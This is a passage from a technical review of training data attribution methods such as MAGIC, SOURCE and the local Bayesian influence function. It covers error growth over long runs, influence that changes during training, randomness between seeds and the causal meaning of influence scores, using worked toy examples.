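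Deng and colleagues use the dropped terms to flag large errors without retraining. They add up the terms along the original run to estimate the size of each example's error, assuming that later steps leave earlier errors unchanged. On two small MNIST networks, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true size of the error. Those runs had only 78 steps, over which growth of 0.5% per step would multiply an error by 1.5. Over the 30,518 steps of Lee and colleagues' run, the same growth would multiply it by $10^{66}$, so the estimate can't be used there in its present form.

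### Do these explanations fit MAGIC?

MAGIC differentiates the AdamW update, so a mismatched optimiser cannot explain its failure on long runs. Run length is a more likely explanation, since Lee and colleagues' results got worse as their windows grew from 100 to 400 steps at a constant learning rate.

But the GPT-2 results do not fit the explanation that dropping the second-order terms is the main problem. Quirke and colleagues found an LDS of 0.983 for MAGIC after 288 steps with a peak learning rate of $8\times10^{-4}$, while Deng and colleagues found 0.327 after 96 steps at $10^{-4}$. If that explanation were right, the longer run with the larger learning rate should have done worse. One test removes random subsets and the other removes single examples, but this difference probably matters little. Chen and colleagues show that when the effects of examples are additive, the correlation over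 random subsets equals the correlation between the estimated and exact scores of the individual examples.

A likelier reason is that Deng and colleagues approximate more than the response to a change in weight. They replace each Hessian with an average of products of per-example gradients, and for the language models they follow only small random subsets of the parameters. MAGIC makes neither approximation. Deng and colleagues count the resulting errors as part of the first-order expansion's error, so their measurements probably overstate the error of an exact derivative. They acknowledge that extending their analysis to MAGIC remains open.

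The number of steps doesn't set the limit by itself either. MAGIC worked over 600 steps for ResNet-9, but on the 86-million-parameter model it was already failing at 200. That model was learning a new skill from scratch, whereas the GPT-2 and Gemma-2B runs began from pretrained weights and the ResNet-9 had been altered to train smoothly. Batch sizes differed too. Any of these could change how fast small differences grow, and no experiment has yet varied them one at a time. Until one does, anyone using exact scores in a new setting needs to check them by retraining on a few dozen subsets.

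Deng and colleagues propose choosing training data by looking only a few steps ahead. Their method scores each candidate example by its effect on the validation loss $K$ steps later and trains on the best candidates. On MNIST, the best $K$ was 5 at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, 10 at $10^{-3}$ and 25, the largest value tried, at $10^{-4}$. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on half of the candidates with $K=2$, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 1.89, compared with 1.96 when they chose the data with scores from a complete earlier run. Looking only a few steps ahead avoids most of the accumulated error, but the scores cannot explain what the finished model does, because an example's effect two steps later may fade or reverse by the end of training.

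## Does an example's influence change in the course of training?

An example's influence can change during training, but "influence at step $k$" can mean two things. One is how using the example at step $k$ affects the final model, which unrolling gives as one term of its sum. The other is how sensitive the model saved at step $k$ is to the example's weight, which one can track by computing the local BIF at successive checkpoints.

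The three-point example shows that the two can have opposite signs. Suppose that gradient descent starts at $w=0$ with a step size of one half and makes one pass through the data, using the points 0 and 1 in the first stage and 5 in the second. The parameter is 0.5 after the first stage and 2.75 after the second. Let the query loss be $(w-2)^2/2$. The step on $x=1$ raised $w$ by 0.5, and half of that increase remained after the step on $x=5$, which moved $w$ past 2. Using $x=1$ therefore left the final $w$ further from 2, so its unrolled score is +0.19. Skipping it would have lowered the final query loss from 0.28 to 0.125.

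The local BIF of $x=1$, with a localisation strength of 30, is −0.015 at the end of the first stage and −0.035 at the end of the second. At the first checkpoint, where $w=0.5$, more weight on $x=1$ would pull the parameter up towards 2. At the second, where $w=2.75$, it would pull the parameter back down towards 2. More weight on the example would improve both checkpoints, but training on it at the point when the run did made the final model worse.

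The checkpoint score also changes sign between the two stages. At $w=1.5$ it would be +0.007, because the example pulls $w$ down, away from 2. This model has one minimum and learns smoothly, so a sign change alone is not evidence that a model has entered a new stage of learning.

### Why influence might peak between stages

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, predict changing influence from singular learning theory, which describes Bayesian learning in singular models. In a regular model, the posterior narrows around one solution as data accumulate. In a singular model, it can jump from one region of parameter space to another. After $n$ examples, the probability of a region is roughly proportional to

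$$e^{-(nL+\lambda\log n)},$$

where $L$ is the lowest average loss in the region and $\lambda$ is its local learning coefficient, which is lower for more degenerate solutions. With little data, a simple solution can win despite a higher loss. The loss term grows faster than the complexity term, so a more complex solution with a lower loss eventually takes over. If the losses differ by 0.01 and the coefficients by 5, the switch comes at about 4,200 examples.

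During the switch, the posterior covers both regions, $U$ and $V$, with probabilities $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$. The covariance between the loss on example $m$ and the query loss $f$ then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f,\ell_m)=\text{average covariance within a region}+\pi_U\pi_V\,(\bar f_U-\bar f_V)(\bar\ell_{m,U}-\bar\ell_{m,V}).$$

The bars denote average losses within a region. The product $\pi_U\pi_V$ is largest when the regions are equally likely and close to zero when one dominates. Suppose the covariance within each region is 0.01, and moving from $U$ to $V$ lowers the example's loss by 1 but raises the query loss by 0.4. The score is −0.006 when one region has 99% of the probability, and it peaks at +0.09 when the split is even. As the probability shifts from one region to the other, the example therefore goes from slightly helpful to clearly harmful and back.

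This argument applies less directly to a measured local BIF, because the Gaussian around the checkpoint confines the distribution and a short sampling chain is unlikely to visit two separate regions. If the chain stays in one region, the term responsible for the predicted peak is missing, and any measured peak must come from changes within that region. Also, no one has proved that training by gradient descent follows the Bayesian sequence of stages, which Lee, Smith and colleagues call the main theoretical gap in their work.

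### A network that learns a hierarchy

The toy model is a two-layer linear network with 50 hidden units that learns 15 features of eight objects. The objects form a hierarchy that splits first into animals and plants, then splits the animals into mammals and birds, and ends in individual species such as dog and cat. Saxe and colleagues had already shown that such a network learns the broad distinctions first.

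The mathematics is simple enough to solve. A singular value decomposition splits the correlations between objects and features into patterns called *modes*. If mode $k$ has strength $s_k$ in the data and starts at strength $g_k^0$ in the network, its strength after training for time $t$ is

$$g_k(t)=\frac{s_k\,e^{2s_kt/\tau}}{e^{2s_kt/\tau}-1+s_k/g_k^0},$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale. From a small start, each mode stays near zero, rises quickly, and levels off at $s_k$. A mode of twice the strength rises in about half the time. Changing an object's weight alters both the strengths and the directions of the modes. The resulting change in the query loss depends on $g_k(t)$, so it varies over training. (The derivation is approximate, because it leaves the correlations among the inputs unchanged when an object's weight changes.)

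The result for "dog" and "sparrow" shows how a helpful example can become harmful. More weight on "dog" helps with "sparrow" while the network is learning to separate animals from plants, but harms it later, when the network is learning to separate mammals from birds. Suppose that the network still predicts the same value $c$ for both animals on a feature that is 1 for dogs and −1 for sparrows. With equal weights, the best shared prediction is 0. Raising the weight on "dog" moves $c$ towards 1 at a rate of one half, which raises the loss on "sparrow". This conflict disappears once the network can make a separate prediction for each animal.

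Lee, Smith and colleagues checked both predictions by retraining the network without "dog" and comparing each object's loss with that of the original run throughout training. The differences changed sign and peaked in a pattern similar to that of the local BIF and the analytic result. The agreement is partly due to selection, because the published BIF curves use the sampler settings that correlated best with retraining. The two methods also measure different things, since the loss difference at time $t$ reflects the absence of "dog" from every earlier step, while the BIF describes the sensitivity of one checkpoint.

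A second retraining experiment better tests influence at a given checkpoint. It removed "dog" for only 100 epochs, starting at different points in the 10,000-epoch run, and added up the change in another object's loss over those epochs. For "cat", removal raised the loss most around epoch 3,000 and lowered it most around epoch 6,000, which is also when the influence score was most negative and most positive, respectively. For "sparrow", the critical time came earlier, as expected from the hierarchy.

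Classical influence with damping, computed at each checkpoint, showed the same general pattern in the toy experiment, so the result does not depend on the Bayesian method. The experiment is therefore good evidence that influence changes during staged learning, but it does not show that posterior jumps cause the changes.

### Brackets and repeated text in language models

Lee, Smith and colleagues studied language models using public checkpoints of Pythia-14M and 600 sequences of 55 tokens from the Pile, the model's training corpus. They sorted tokens into classes, such as opening brackets, closing brackets and word endings, and averaged the normalised BIF between classes.

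Influence between opening and closing brackets was helpful very early in training, but soon became harmful as the model learned to tell them apart. No retraining experiment checked this reversal. Another class contained tokens that a model can predict by copying from earlier in the text, an ability called *induction*. For example, if "A B" has appeared and "A" comes again, the model can predict "B". Influence between induction tokens grew for some 30,000 steps, starting at about step 128, and then weakened. Earlier research had found a similar rise and fall in Pythia's induction circuit.

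The public checkpoints were too far apart to show the transition in detail, so the team trained another Pythia-14M and saved it every 100 steps for 20,000 steps. They measured influence on sequences of random tokens whose second half repeated the first. Different sequences shared no tokens, so token overlap could not create a correlation between them. As induction developed, influence between the repeated halves of different sequences rose sharply, while influence involving the unrepeated halves stayed low. The attention heads that perform induction began to change shortly before the scores did, so in this run the scores did not give early warning of the transition.

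The team then quadrupled the weight of induction tokens during one 500-step window in the training of a 3-million-parameter model, keeping the initial parameters and data order fixed.

| Window with extra weight | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| Starting at step 0 or 1,000 | Delayed or disrupted |
| Starting at step 2,000 | Similar timing to the unmodified run |
| Starting at step 4,000 or 5,000 | Formed as early as step 5,000, against about 7,000 without extra weight |

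Retraining therefore confirmed that the same extra weight can help or hinder depending on when it is applied. The results are weaker evidence that the BIF identifies the right time to apply it. The BIF in the unmodified run mostly fell over this period, so one could have predicted from the step number alone that later windows work better. The experiment also measured the behaviour of attention heads rather than the loss on a query, so it does not test the size of the scores.

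### Could the sampler cause the changes?

Raw covariances depend on how much the losses fluctuate. If all the fluctuations halve during training, every covariance falls to a quarter, even if the same examples still help and harm. This could create a false peak in influence but not a false change of sign. The language-model experiments avoid the problem by using the normalised BIF.

The same sampler settings can also have different effects at different checkpoints. In the Pythia experiments, the localisation was equivalent to a damping of about 0.5 to 4, relative to the Hessian of the average loss. If the curvature in one direction grows from 0.1 to 10 during training, the localisation mainly limits the sampler's movement in that direction at first, and the data mainly limits it later. The sampler also adapts its steps to the size of the gradients, so 200 draws may explore much more of the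 distribution at one checkpoint than at another. Either effect could change a score's ranking, and possibly its sign.

Lee, Smith and colleagues report that the overall patterns changed little across the settings they tried. The artificial sequences provide better evidence against sampler drift as the explanation, because the repeated and unrepeated halves came from the same sampling chains. A general drift should have affected both, but only the scores between repeated halves rose. The bracket result has no comparable control. The obvious next test would be to retrain with more weight on brackets at different points in training.

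### Following a single use to the end of training

*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) addresses the other question of how using an example at one step affects the final model. For each use, the method stores a vector called a *data value embedding*, which is that use's term in the unrolled sum before multiplication by a query gradient. A later query then needs only a dot product between its gradient and each stored vector.

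To compute the embeddings, they approximate each batch's Hessian by a sum of products of its examples' gradients. If $g_m$ is the gradient of example $m$ at step $s$, its embedding is

$$v_m=\eta_s\Big(g_m-\sum_{t>s}\sum_{z\in B_t}(g_z^\top g_m)\,v_z\Big).$$

The method computes each later gradient $g_z$ at its own training step, so it can work backwards from the end of the run. The score is $-\nabla f(\theta_T)^\top v_m$. Later examples with similar gradients reduce an early example's influence. For instance, a text on quantum computing affects the final model less if many similar texts follow it. The method compresses the gradients and treats each layer separately to save storage.

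For Pythia-410M, trained on 1% of the Pile, influence scores were averaged within each batch, using loss on held-out text as the query. Influence was very high during a short initial phase, then stayed low for a long period, and rose gradually towards the end. Large early gradients explain the initial phase. Afterwards gradients changed more slowly, and later batches had fewer steps left for their effect to fade.

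This pattern needs careful reading because the scores are divided by the learning rate, which rose from near zero over the first 2,000 steps and later decayed. At step 20 the rate was about 1% of its peak, so a batch there had about a hundredth of the effect of a batch with the same score at the peak rate. The approximation may also contribute to the late rise. As with SOURCE, the approximate curvature is never negative, so with small enough steps a change made early in training cannot grow later. By contrast, in the failed full-run attribution by Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, the exact sweep grew as it went backwards, which gives early steps more weight.

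Researchers have checked the embeddings against retraining only on MNIST. For a small convolutional network, the rank correlation with the true effect was 0.818 when an example was removed from one epoch and 0.682 when it was removed from all ten. The single-epoch test always removed the example from the last epoch, so it provides little evidence about early uses. The Pythia experiment also applied a formula for SGD to a model trained with AdamW, a mismatch that Deng and colleagues found can greatly reduce accuracy. The late rise disappeared when a pretrained GPT-2 continued training on the Pile.

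As a practical test, Wang, Song and colleagues chose training batches by gradient similarity to held-out text, but only during parts of the run. Selecting batches in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000, which they put at less than half of the run together, gave 96% of the benefit of selecting throughout. Selecting only in the first 2,000 steps, less than 4% of the run, gave about half of the benefit.

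Other measures give different patterns over time. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) scores an example by how far its update moves the parameters towards their final values. For Pythia-1.4B, the average score peaked at around step 40,000 of 143,000. Literature aligned better with the path to the final parameters early in training, and scientific and technical text aligned better later. The scores measure progress through parameter space, not influence on a particular query, and the paper did not test them by retraining.

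Measured losses also suggest that timing matters. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the Pythia models' predictions of a batch improved from just before they trained on it to a later checkpoint, then subtracted the improvement on held-out text over the same period. The difference is the effect of training on the batch, if predictions of both sets of text would otherwise have improved equally. This effect depended on the learning rate and on the batch's position in the data, and it lasted longer in larger models. The method measures only how training on a batch affects predictions of that same batch, averaged over its examples.

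### Reading a score from the final checkpoint

A local BIF at the final checkpoint describes how the finished model would respond to a change in an example's weight. It can be close to zero for an example that was essential earlier in training. In the toy model, once the network predicts every feature correctly, all the loss gradients vanish and so does nearly all of the influence. These near-zero scores do not mean that the network could have learned the features without those examples.

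An unrolled score counts earlier uses, but Lee, Smith and colleagues point out that helpful and harmful contributions can cancel in the sum. In the three-step run of the three-point example, with the query at 3, the uses of $x=1$ contribute −0.083, −0.047 and +0.003. The cancellation is slight here, but it could hide most of an example's history in a longer run. Keeping the terms separate, as data value embeddings do, avoids this.

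Separate terms still measure only effects on the final model. To find which data helped an ability emerge at step 5,000, one would start the backward sweep from a checkpoint near that step, with the ability as the query. SOURCE's segments offer a coarser version of this. The accurate window scores of Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues cover only the data used inside each window. A local BIF at the same checkpoint would instead suggest which data to add next.

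## Do the scores describe one model or the training procedure?

Training twice on the same data usually gives two different models, because the initial parameters and the order of the batches are random. An influence score can therefore estimate how different data would have changed one particular run, or how it would change the average result across runs. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes from recent work that researchers should separate the target of a score from the approximation used to estimate it. A method that is exact for one of these targets can get the sign wrong for the other.

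### How much runs differ

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports how much the final loss varies between language models with 300 million parameters, using five runs for each source of randomness. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the initial parameters and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial parameters varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Estimates from five runs are too rough to distinguish these figures. If the two sources contributed independently, varying both would give a standard deviation of about 0.0105, so it seems that either source alone produces most of the variation.

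*The FID Lottery* (2026) found a similar overlap in an image generator. It also describes a control that keeps the initial parameters, data order and training noise the same. Runs can still differ under this control because the order in which several GPUs add up a gradient can vary, which changes the rounding. Reusing a seed therefore may not be enough to repeat a run exactly.

### Two correct answers for one example

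In the three-point example, suppose training makes one pass from $w=0$ with a step size of one half, and the query is at 3. The points can be visited in six orders. Deleting $x=1$ means skipping its step and leaving the other two in their original positions in the order.

| Order | Final $w$ | Query loss | Change in query loss if $x=1$ is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 5 | 2.75 | 0.031 | +0.094 |
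| 1, 0, 5 | 2.625 | 0.070 | +0.055 |
| 1, 5, 0 | 1.375 | 1.320 | +0.211 |
| 0, 5, 1 | 1.75 | 0.781 | −0.656 |
| 5, 0, 1 | 1.125 | 1.758 | −0.227 |
| 5, 1, 0 | 0.875 | 2.258 | −0.727 |

The example helps if it comes before 5, when it pulls $w$ up from near zero, and harms if it comes after 5, when it pulls $w$ back down. On average, deleting it lowers the query loss by 0.208. That average is correct for the training procedure but has the wrong sign for half of the runs.

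Suppose a method does not use the order and predicts a rise of 0.1. Its squared error, averaged over the six orders, is 0.229. Of this, 0.095 is the squared distance between the prediction and the average effect, which a better method could remove by predicting −0.208. The other 0.134 is the variance of the true effect between orders. Ilyas and Engstrom use this decomposition and call the two terms reducible and irreducible error. A method that uses the order can also remove the second term by predicting each row separately, which they call *single-model attribution*.

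Averaging the correct answers for every run gives the answer for the procedure, since the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. But the rows of the table can't be recovered from their average, which would also be −0.208 if deleting the example lowered the loss by 0.208 in every run. In this sense, as Ilyas and Engstrom point out, single-model attribution is the harder problem.

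Averaging exact derivatives is less reliable than averaging exact effects. Take the earlier function with ripples, and let the ripples fall in a different place in each run:

$$f(\beta)=\beta+0.01\sin(1000\beta+\varphi),$$

where $\varphi$ is random. Averaged over runs, the measurement is just $\beta$, with a slope of 1. But the slopes of single runs range from −9 to 11, so it takes about 5,000 runs to bring the standard error of their average down to 0.1. Deleting the example changes the measurement by between −1.02 and −0.98 in every run, so retraining once with the same $\varphi$ would give a better answer.

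### When noise hides single examples

If someone retrains without $x=1$ but also draws a new random order, the change in loss has a standard deviation of 1.09, about five times the average effect. Keeping the same order would reduce the standard deviation to 0.37.

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured how serious this problem is for neural networks. To test every pair of training and test images, they used very small training sets: 150 images of three MNIST digits, and 500 images from CIFAR-10. They trained with and without each image, using ten seeds and keeping the last five checkpoints of each run. They then ran a t-test for each pair to check whether the effect of deletion stood out from the noise. The average p-values for a two-layer convolutional network were as follows.

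| Source of randomness | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial parameters | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Batch composition | 0.025 | 0.487 |

Larger models were noisier. With only the batches varying on MNIST, the average p-value rose from 0.025 to 0.370 when the network had a third layer, and to 0.786 for a vision transformer. These averages are useful mainly for comparison, because the test seems to overestimate the noise. If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give p-values averaging 0.5, well below the vision transformer's 0.786.

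Nguyen and colleagues also found that the average scores from influence functions and gradient similarity did not correlate with the average effects of retraining. The spread of the scores did correlate with the spread of the true effects, so the methods gave some indication of which pairs were stable. They advised trusting attribution only for pairs whose effect is consistent across seeds. Such pairs were rare but appeared in most experiments.

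That advice suits questions about the procedure, but it is too strict for questions about one run. The point $x=1$ would fail a consistency test even though it has a definite effect in each run. The same distinction applies to *f-INE* (2025), which studies influence scores from two MNIST runs that differ only in the order of two images. It proposes a hypothesis test on distributions in place of scores from a single run. Scores that change between runs are a problem for someone cleaning a dataset for future models, but they may be correct for someone explaining one model.

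### Influence on a distribution

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats the randomness of training as part of what attribution should explain. In this framework, a training run is one draw from a dataset-dependent distribution over models. The *distributional influence* of an example is the difference between the distributions of a measurement for models trained with and without that example.

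One can measure this difference by comparing the means, the variances, or the whole distributions, using the Wasserstein distance for the last. For equal numbers of outcomes, this distance is the root mean square of the gaps between outcomes paired in sorted order. In the six-order example, deleting $x=1$ lowers the mean query loss by 0.208 and its variance from 0.684 to 0.494, and moves the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of 0.42. The LDS averages the retrained losses over seeds, so it tests only predictions of the mean.

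To estimate these quantities without retraining, the method trains several models on the full data and uses unrolling to predict how each would change if the example were removed. The predicted models serve as approximate draws from the distribution of models trained without the example.

The choice of measure affects which training data rank as most influential. In a synthetic regression task, removing one training point moved the mean prediction modestly but made the retrained models disagree much more. A ranking by mean influence put a different point first. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also retrained small networks without random subsets of the data and ranked the subsets by their true effects. The top tenth by change in mean and the top tenth by change in variance overlapped by 8% on one dataset and 11% on another, about what chance would give. Every method they tested except unrolling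 was poor at predicting changes in variance across subsets. Influence functions did find individual MNIST images whose removal reduced the variance, as retraining confirmed.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also revisited leave-one-out retraining, the test on which Basu and colleagues had found influence functions fragile. They trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete and used unrolling to predict the effect of deleting single examples. In run-by-run comparisons, the predictions had almost no correlation with the true effects. With averaging over hundreds of seeds, the correlation approached 0.9, even though the original and retrained models used independent seeds. They conclude that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". The experiment supports this for unrolling in a small network, but it does not establish that classical influence functions would do as well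 in the larger networks where they had failed.

### Influence functions without convexity

Unrolling reduces to the classical formula when full-batch gradient descent stays at a minimum with positive curvature in every direction. The same paper extends this result to SGD on losses with flat directions and many minima. Write $r$ for the derivative of the parameters with respect to the weight of example $m$. When the learning rate is small, the unrolling equation behaves like

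$$\frac{dr}{ds}=-(Hr+g_m),$$

where $s$ is the sum of the learning rates so far, $H$ is the Hessian of the summed training loss and $g_m$ is the example's gradient. Near a minimum, $H$ and $g_m$ are almost constant, and each direction can be followed separately. In a direction with positive curvature $h$, $r$ settles at $-g_m/h$, which is the classical value. In a flat direction, $r$ grows without limit if the example still has a gradient there. If it has none, $r$ keeps whatever value the earlier steps gave it. In a direction of negative curvature, $r$ grows exponentially.

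The theorem makes this precise. If SGD approaches local minima rather than saddle points, $r$ approaches the set of vectors

$$-H^+g_m+v,$$

evaluated at those minima. Here $H^+$ is the *pseudoinverse*, which inverts the nonzero curvatures and ignores flat directions, and $v$ is a movement in the flat directions that depends on the history of the run. The proof doesn't need convexity or a unique minimum, but it does need these conditions:

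- The Hessian and the example's gradient are bounded and change smoothly with the parameters.
- The learning rates add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as with a rate of $1/t$ at step $t$.
- The parameters and the derivative $r$ both stay bounded throughout training.
- At every local minimum, the example's gradient has no component in a flat direction.
- The nonzero curvatures at the minima stay above some fixed positive value.
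- Near the minima, gradient descent with very small steps converges uniformly and fast enough.

These conditions are much weaker than strong convexity, but they are still restrictive. The third requires the derivative to stay bounded, but its growth is the main difficulty in long language-model runs. The second describes training that continues indefinitely, and the theorem covers plain SGD rather than AdamW.

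Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the theorem on the concrete data. As training went on, the correlation between the predictions of unrolling and classical influence functions rose to about 0.9, and was higher for smaller learning rates. The query gradient had almost no component in the flat directions, so the missing term $v$ mattered little. This is evidence that the two methods agree in a small network, but it doesn't show that either predicts retraining.

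The limit also describes only how each run's own minimum moves. Suppose 60% of runs reach a minimum with a query loss of 1 and the rest reach one with a loss of 2. If deleting an example changes the split to 50–50 but leaves both minima in place, the average loss rises from 1.4 to 1.5. The classical score is zero at both minima, so averaging it over any number of models would not capture this rise.

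A second theorem in the paper replaces SGD with a *Boltzmann distribution*, whose density is proportional to $e^{-\tau L}$, where $L$ is the training loss. As $\tau$ grows, the distribution concentrates on the global minima. The classical formula then gives the smooth shift of the parameters that best approximates, to leading order, the distribution without the example. The theorem assumes that the example's loss is the same at every global minimum, so it doesn't cover examples whose loss differs between those minima.

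### What the Bayesian score assumes about training

Kreer and colleagues describe the local BIF as a form of distributional attribution that predicts a shift in the mean. The distribution is the localised posterior, so the score applies to real training runs only to the extent that their results resemble draws from that posterior.

One argument for a resemblance comes from Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*. With a constant learning rate, SGD moves towards an optimum and then bounces around it. They show that, with suitable settings, the distribution of these positions approximates a Bayesian posterior. In the three-point example, if every step uses one point at random, the variance of $w$ settles at

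$$\frac{14\,\eta}{3(2-\eta)}.$$

A learning rate of $2/15$ makes this $1/3$, the variance of the posterior with a flat prior.

The learning rate in the three-point example has to match only one variance, whereas a network has a different variance in every direction. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) states that for SGD to behave like Langevin sampling, the gradient noise must be equally strong in all directions and must not change as the parameters move. Developers also usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which makes the parameters bounce around less. At a rate of 0.01, the variance in the three-point example would be 0.023, about a fourteenth of the posterior's.

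In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared networks by the functions they learn rather than by their parameters. In each experiment, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks until each classified every training example correctly. They counted how often each pattern of answers on a test set appeared, then estimated that pattern's Bayesian probability with a Gaussian process. The frequencies and the estimated probabilities agreed closely for several architectures, datasets and optimisers, even though the Bayesian probabilities of the possible patterns spanned hundreds of orders of magnitude.

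This is good evidence that Bayesian sampling roughly describes which functions SGD finds, at least in the settings Mingard and colleagues tested. The tasks had only two classes, and the Gaussian process is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Changing the optimiser or batch size caused small but measurable differences. Mingard and colleagues also cite Wenzel and colleagues, who found larger gaps when they sampled from networks of finite width.

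Attribution requires SGD and Bayesian sampling to match more closely than these experiments test. Mingard and colleagues compared the two distributions for fixed training sets and did not test how they change when an example is reweighted. Reweighting one example among $n$ typically shifts the distribution by order $1/n$, so the two methods could agree well on which functions are likely and still respond differently to the reweighting.

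Their evidence also concerns the full posterior, whereas the local BIF covers only the neighbourhood of one checkpoint. A sampler that stays in that neighbourhood can't detect a change in how often training reaches some other minimum. The localising Gaussian stays centred on the existing checkpoint, which already reflects the training example. In the three-point example with $\gamma=3$, raising the weight of $x=5$ moves the centre of the localised posterior at a rate of 0.5, while the minimum that full training reaches moves at a rate of 1. If the Gaussian moved with the retrained checkpoint, the posterior's centre would also move at a rate of 1 for any $\gamma$.

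Like the proximal response behind classical influence, the local BIF therefore describes effects near one trained model. Retraining is needed to test whether it also predicts new training runs, and in the CIFAR-10 tests, how well it did so varied widely between seeds.

### Auditing a model and choosing data

The methods discussed so far hold different things fixed.

| Question | What stays fixed | Method |
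|---|---|---|
| How would this run have ended with other data? | Initial parameters, batches and all other random choices | MAGIC |
| How would runs from this starting point end on average? | Initial parameters | SOURCE |
| How would new runs end on average? | Only the training procedure | Scores averaged over models with different seeds |
| How would the average over a chosen distribution near this model change? | Checkpoint, localisation strength and temperature | Local BIF |

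When an auditor asks whether certain documents caused a released model's behaviour, the question is about one training run. An average over new runs could give the wrong sign for the documents' effect, as it does for half of the data orders in the six-order example. The auditor needs the initial parameters, the data order and the optimiser settings to answer exactly. An outsider with only the finished model and the training data can answer only local questions about how that model would respond.

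The auditor also has to specify what "the same run without this document" means. MAGIC sets the document's weight to zero and leaves every other document in its original batch. If a developer instead deletes the document from the dataset and reuses the seed, the shuffle may put the remaining documents in a completely different order. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* studies models whose own behaviour determines their later training data. For these models, deleting one example can also change what they train on next.

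The average score across seeds is the better target for choosing the next model's training data, because the next run will have a new seed. Rankings of individual blocks from one run are a poor guide, since in the arithmetic experiments they barely carried over to another run. SOURCE averages over the order of the batches but not over initial parameters, so it also benefits from using several initializations. With MAGIC, averaging over ten seeds would take the equivalent of 30 to 50 training runs for each query. A developer who wants a procedure that produces similar models every time could also look for examples that raise the variance between runs, which a mean score can't identify.

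How far the two targets diverge depends on the task. Seed noise outweighs the effect of the training subset for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, but Vary and colleagues found much less of it in two language tasks. They estimate the ratio of seed variance to subset variance at 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2 and 0.19 for BERT on QNLI, a text classification task. At those ratios, the loss from one run per subset would correlate with the average loss at about 0.85 for GPT-2 and 0.92 for BERT. A single run is therefore a reasonable guide to the average when comparing large random subsets on these tasks. It would be a much worse guide to the effect of a few examples, because the seed noise stays about the same while the effect of the data shrinks.

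## What can an influence score establish about causes?

The weights on training examples are inputs to training that an experimenter can set, like the learning rate. If the experimenter changes one weight, keeps everything else the same and trains again, they can attribute any difference in the result to that change. An influence score is a causal estimate because it estimates the outcome of such an experiment. A search for training text that resembles an output does not estimate a causal effect, as Lee and colleagues note in their work on arithmetic. A passage can match an output word for word even if the model would have produced that output without it.

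Most people who ask about causes want to know what would happen if they deleted some documents and trained the model again. The methods estimate the results of other experiments, which also differ from each other, so inferring the effect of deletion from a score requires further assumptions. Some of these assumptions fail in ways that making the score more accurate would not fix.

### Is the local BIF only a correlation?

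The local BIF is a covariance between the losses on two texts. Any covariance between them comes from a common cause, the sampled parameters, rather than from one loss affecting the other.

The causal claim is about the effect of the example's weight, not the effect of one loss on the other, so this objection does not apply. The weight $\beta_m$ enters the posterior through the known factor $e^{-\beta_m\ell_m}$. Raising it by a small amount $\epsilon$ multiplies the probability of each parameter setting by $e^{-\epsilon\ell_m}$, up to normalisation, so an analyst can carry out the intervention by reweighting existing draws.

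In the three-point example, raising the weight of $x=5$ by 0.1 changes the probabilities of the three draws, $w=1.5$, 2 and 2.5, from one third each to 0.284, 0.334 and 0.383. The average query loss falls from 0.583 to 0.534, a rate of about −0.50 per unit of weight. Minus the covariance over the same draws, dividing by three rather than two, is also −0.50. No hidden factor can bias this calculation, because the analyst sets the weight and knows exactly how the distribution responds.

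However, the local BIF measures an effect on the posterior, which the analyst defines by setting a localisation strength and a temperature. A training run can respond quite differently. The local BIF is a covariance, so it is symmetric: more weight on one example changes the expected loss on another at the same rate as the reverse. This symmetry does not hold in training. For example, in one pass through the points 0, 1 and 5 with a step size of one half, more weight on 5 raises the final loss on 1 at a rate of 3.94, while more weight on 1 lowers the final loss on 5 at a rate of 0.56. The local BIF is therefore a causal quantity, but its relevance to training needs separate evidence.

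### What each method estimates

The same distinction applies to the other scores. Each is the derivative of some outcome with respect to an example's weight, and each needs an assumption to connect that outcome with real retraining.

| Score | Quantity changed | What stays fixed | Outcome predicted | Assumption that links it to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | The example's weight in the training loss | The other weights; with damping, also closeness to the final parameters | The measurement at the shifted minimum | Training reaches a single minimum and follows it when the weight changes |
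| Local BIF | The example's weight in the localised posterior | The checkpoint, localisation strength and temperature | The average measurement over the posterior | Retrained models shift as the posterior average does |
| SOURCE | The example's weight in every update that uses it | The initial parameters, learning rates and number of steps | The final measurement, averaged over random batches | Gradients and curvature are steady within each segment, and independent between steps |
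| MAGIC | The example's weight in every update that uses it | The initial parameters, every batch and all other random choices | The final measurement of that run | The auditor's question is about that run, repeated with the same random choices |

Of the four scores, MAGIC relies on the weakest assumption because the outcome it differentiates is the result of a training run. But all four scores are derivatives taken where the training data has a weight of one, so using them to claim what deleting data would do also requires the outcome to change roughly linearly as the weight falls to zero.

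### A derivative is not a deletion

A derivative predicts equal and opposite effects for adding an example and removing it. In the three-point example, the classical score of $x=5$ is the exact derivative, but its predictions become less accurate as the weight moves away from one.

| New weight of $x=5$ | Predicted change in query loss | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −0.47 |
| 0.9 | +0.1 | +0.11 |
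| 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.78 |
| 0 | +1 | +2.63 |

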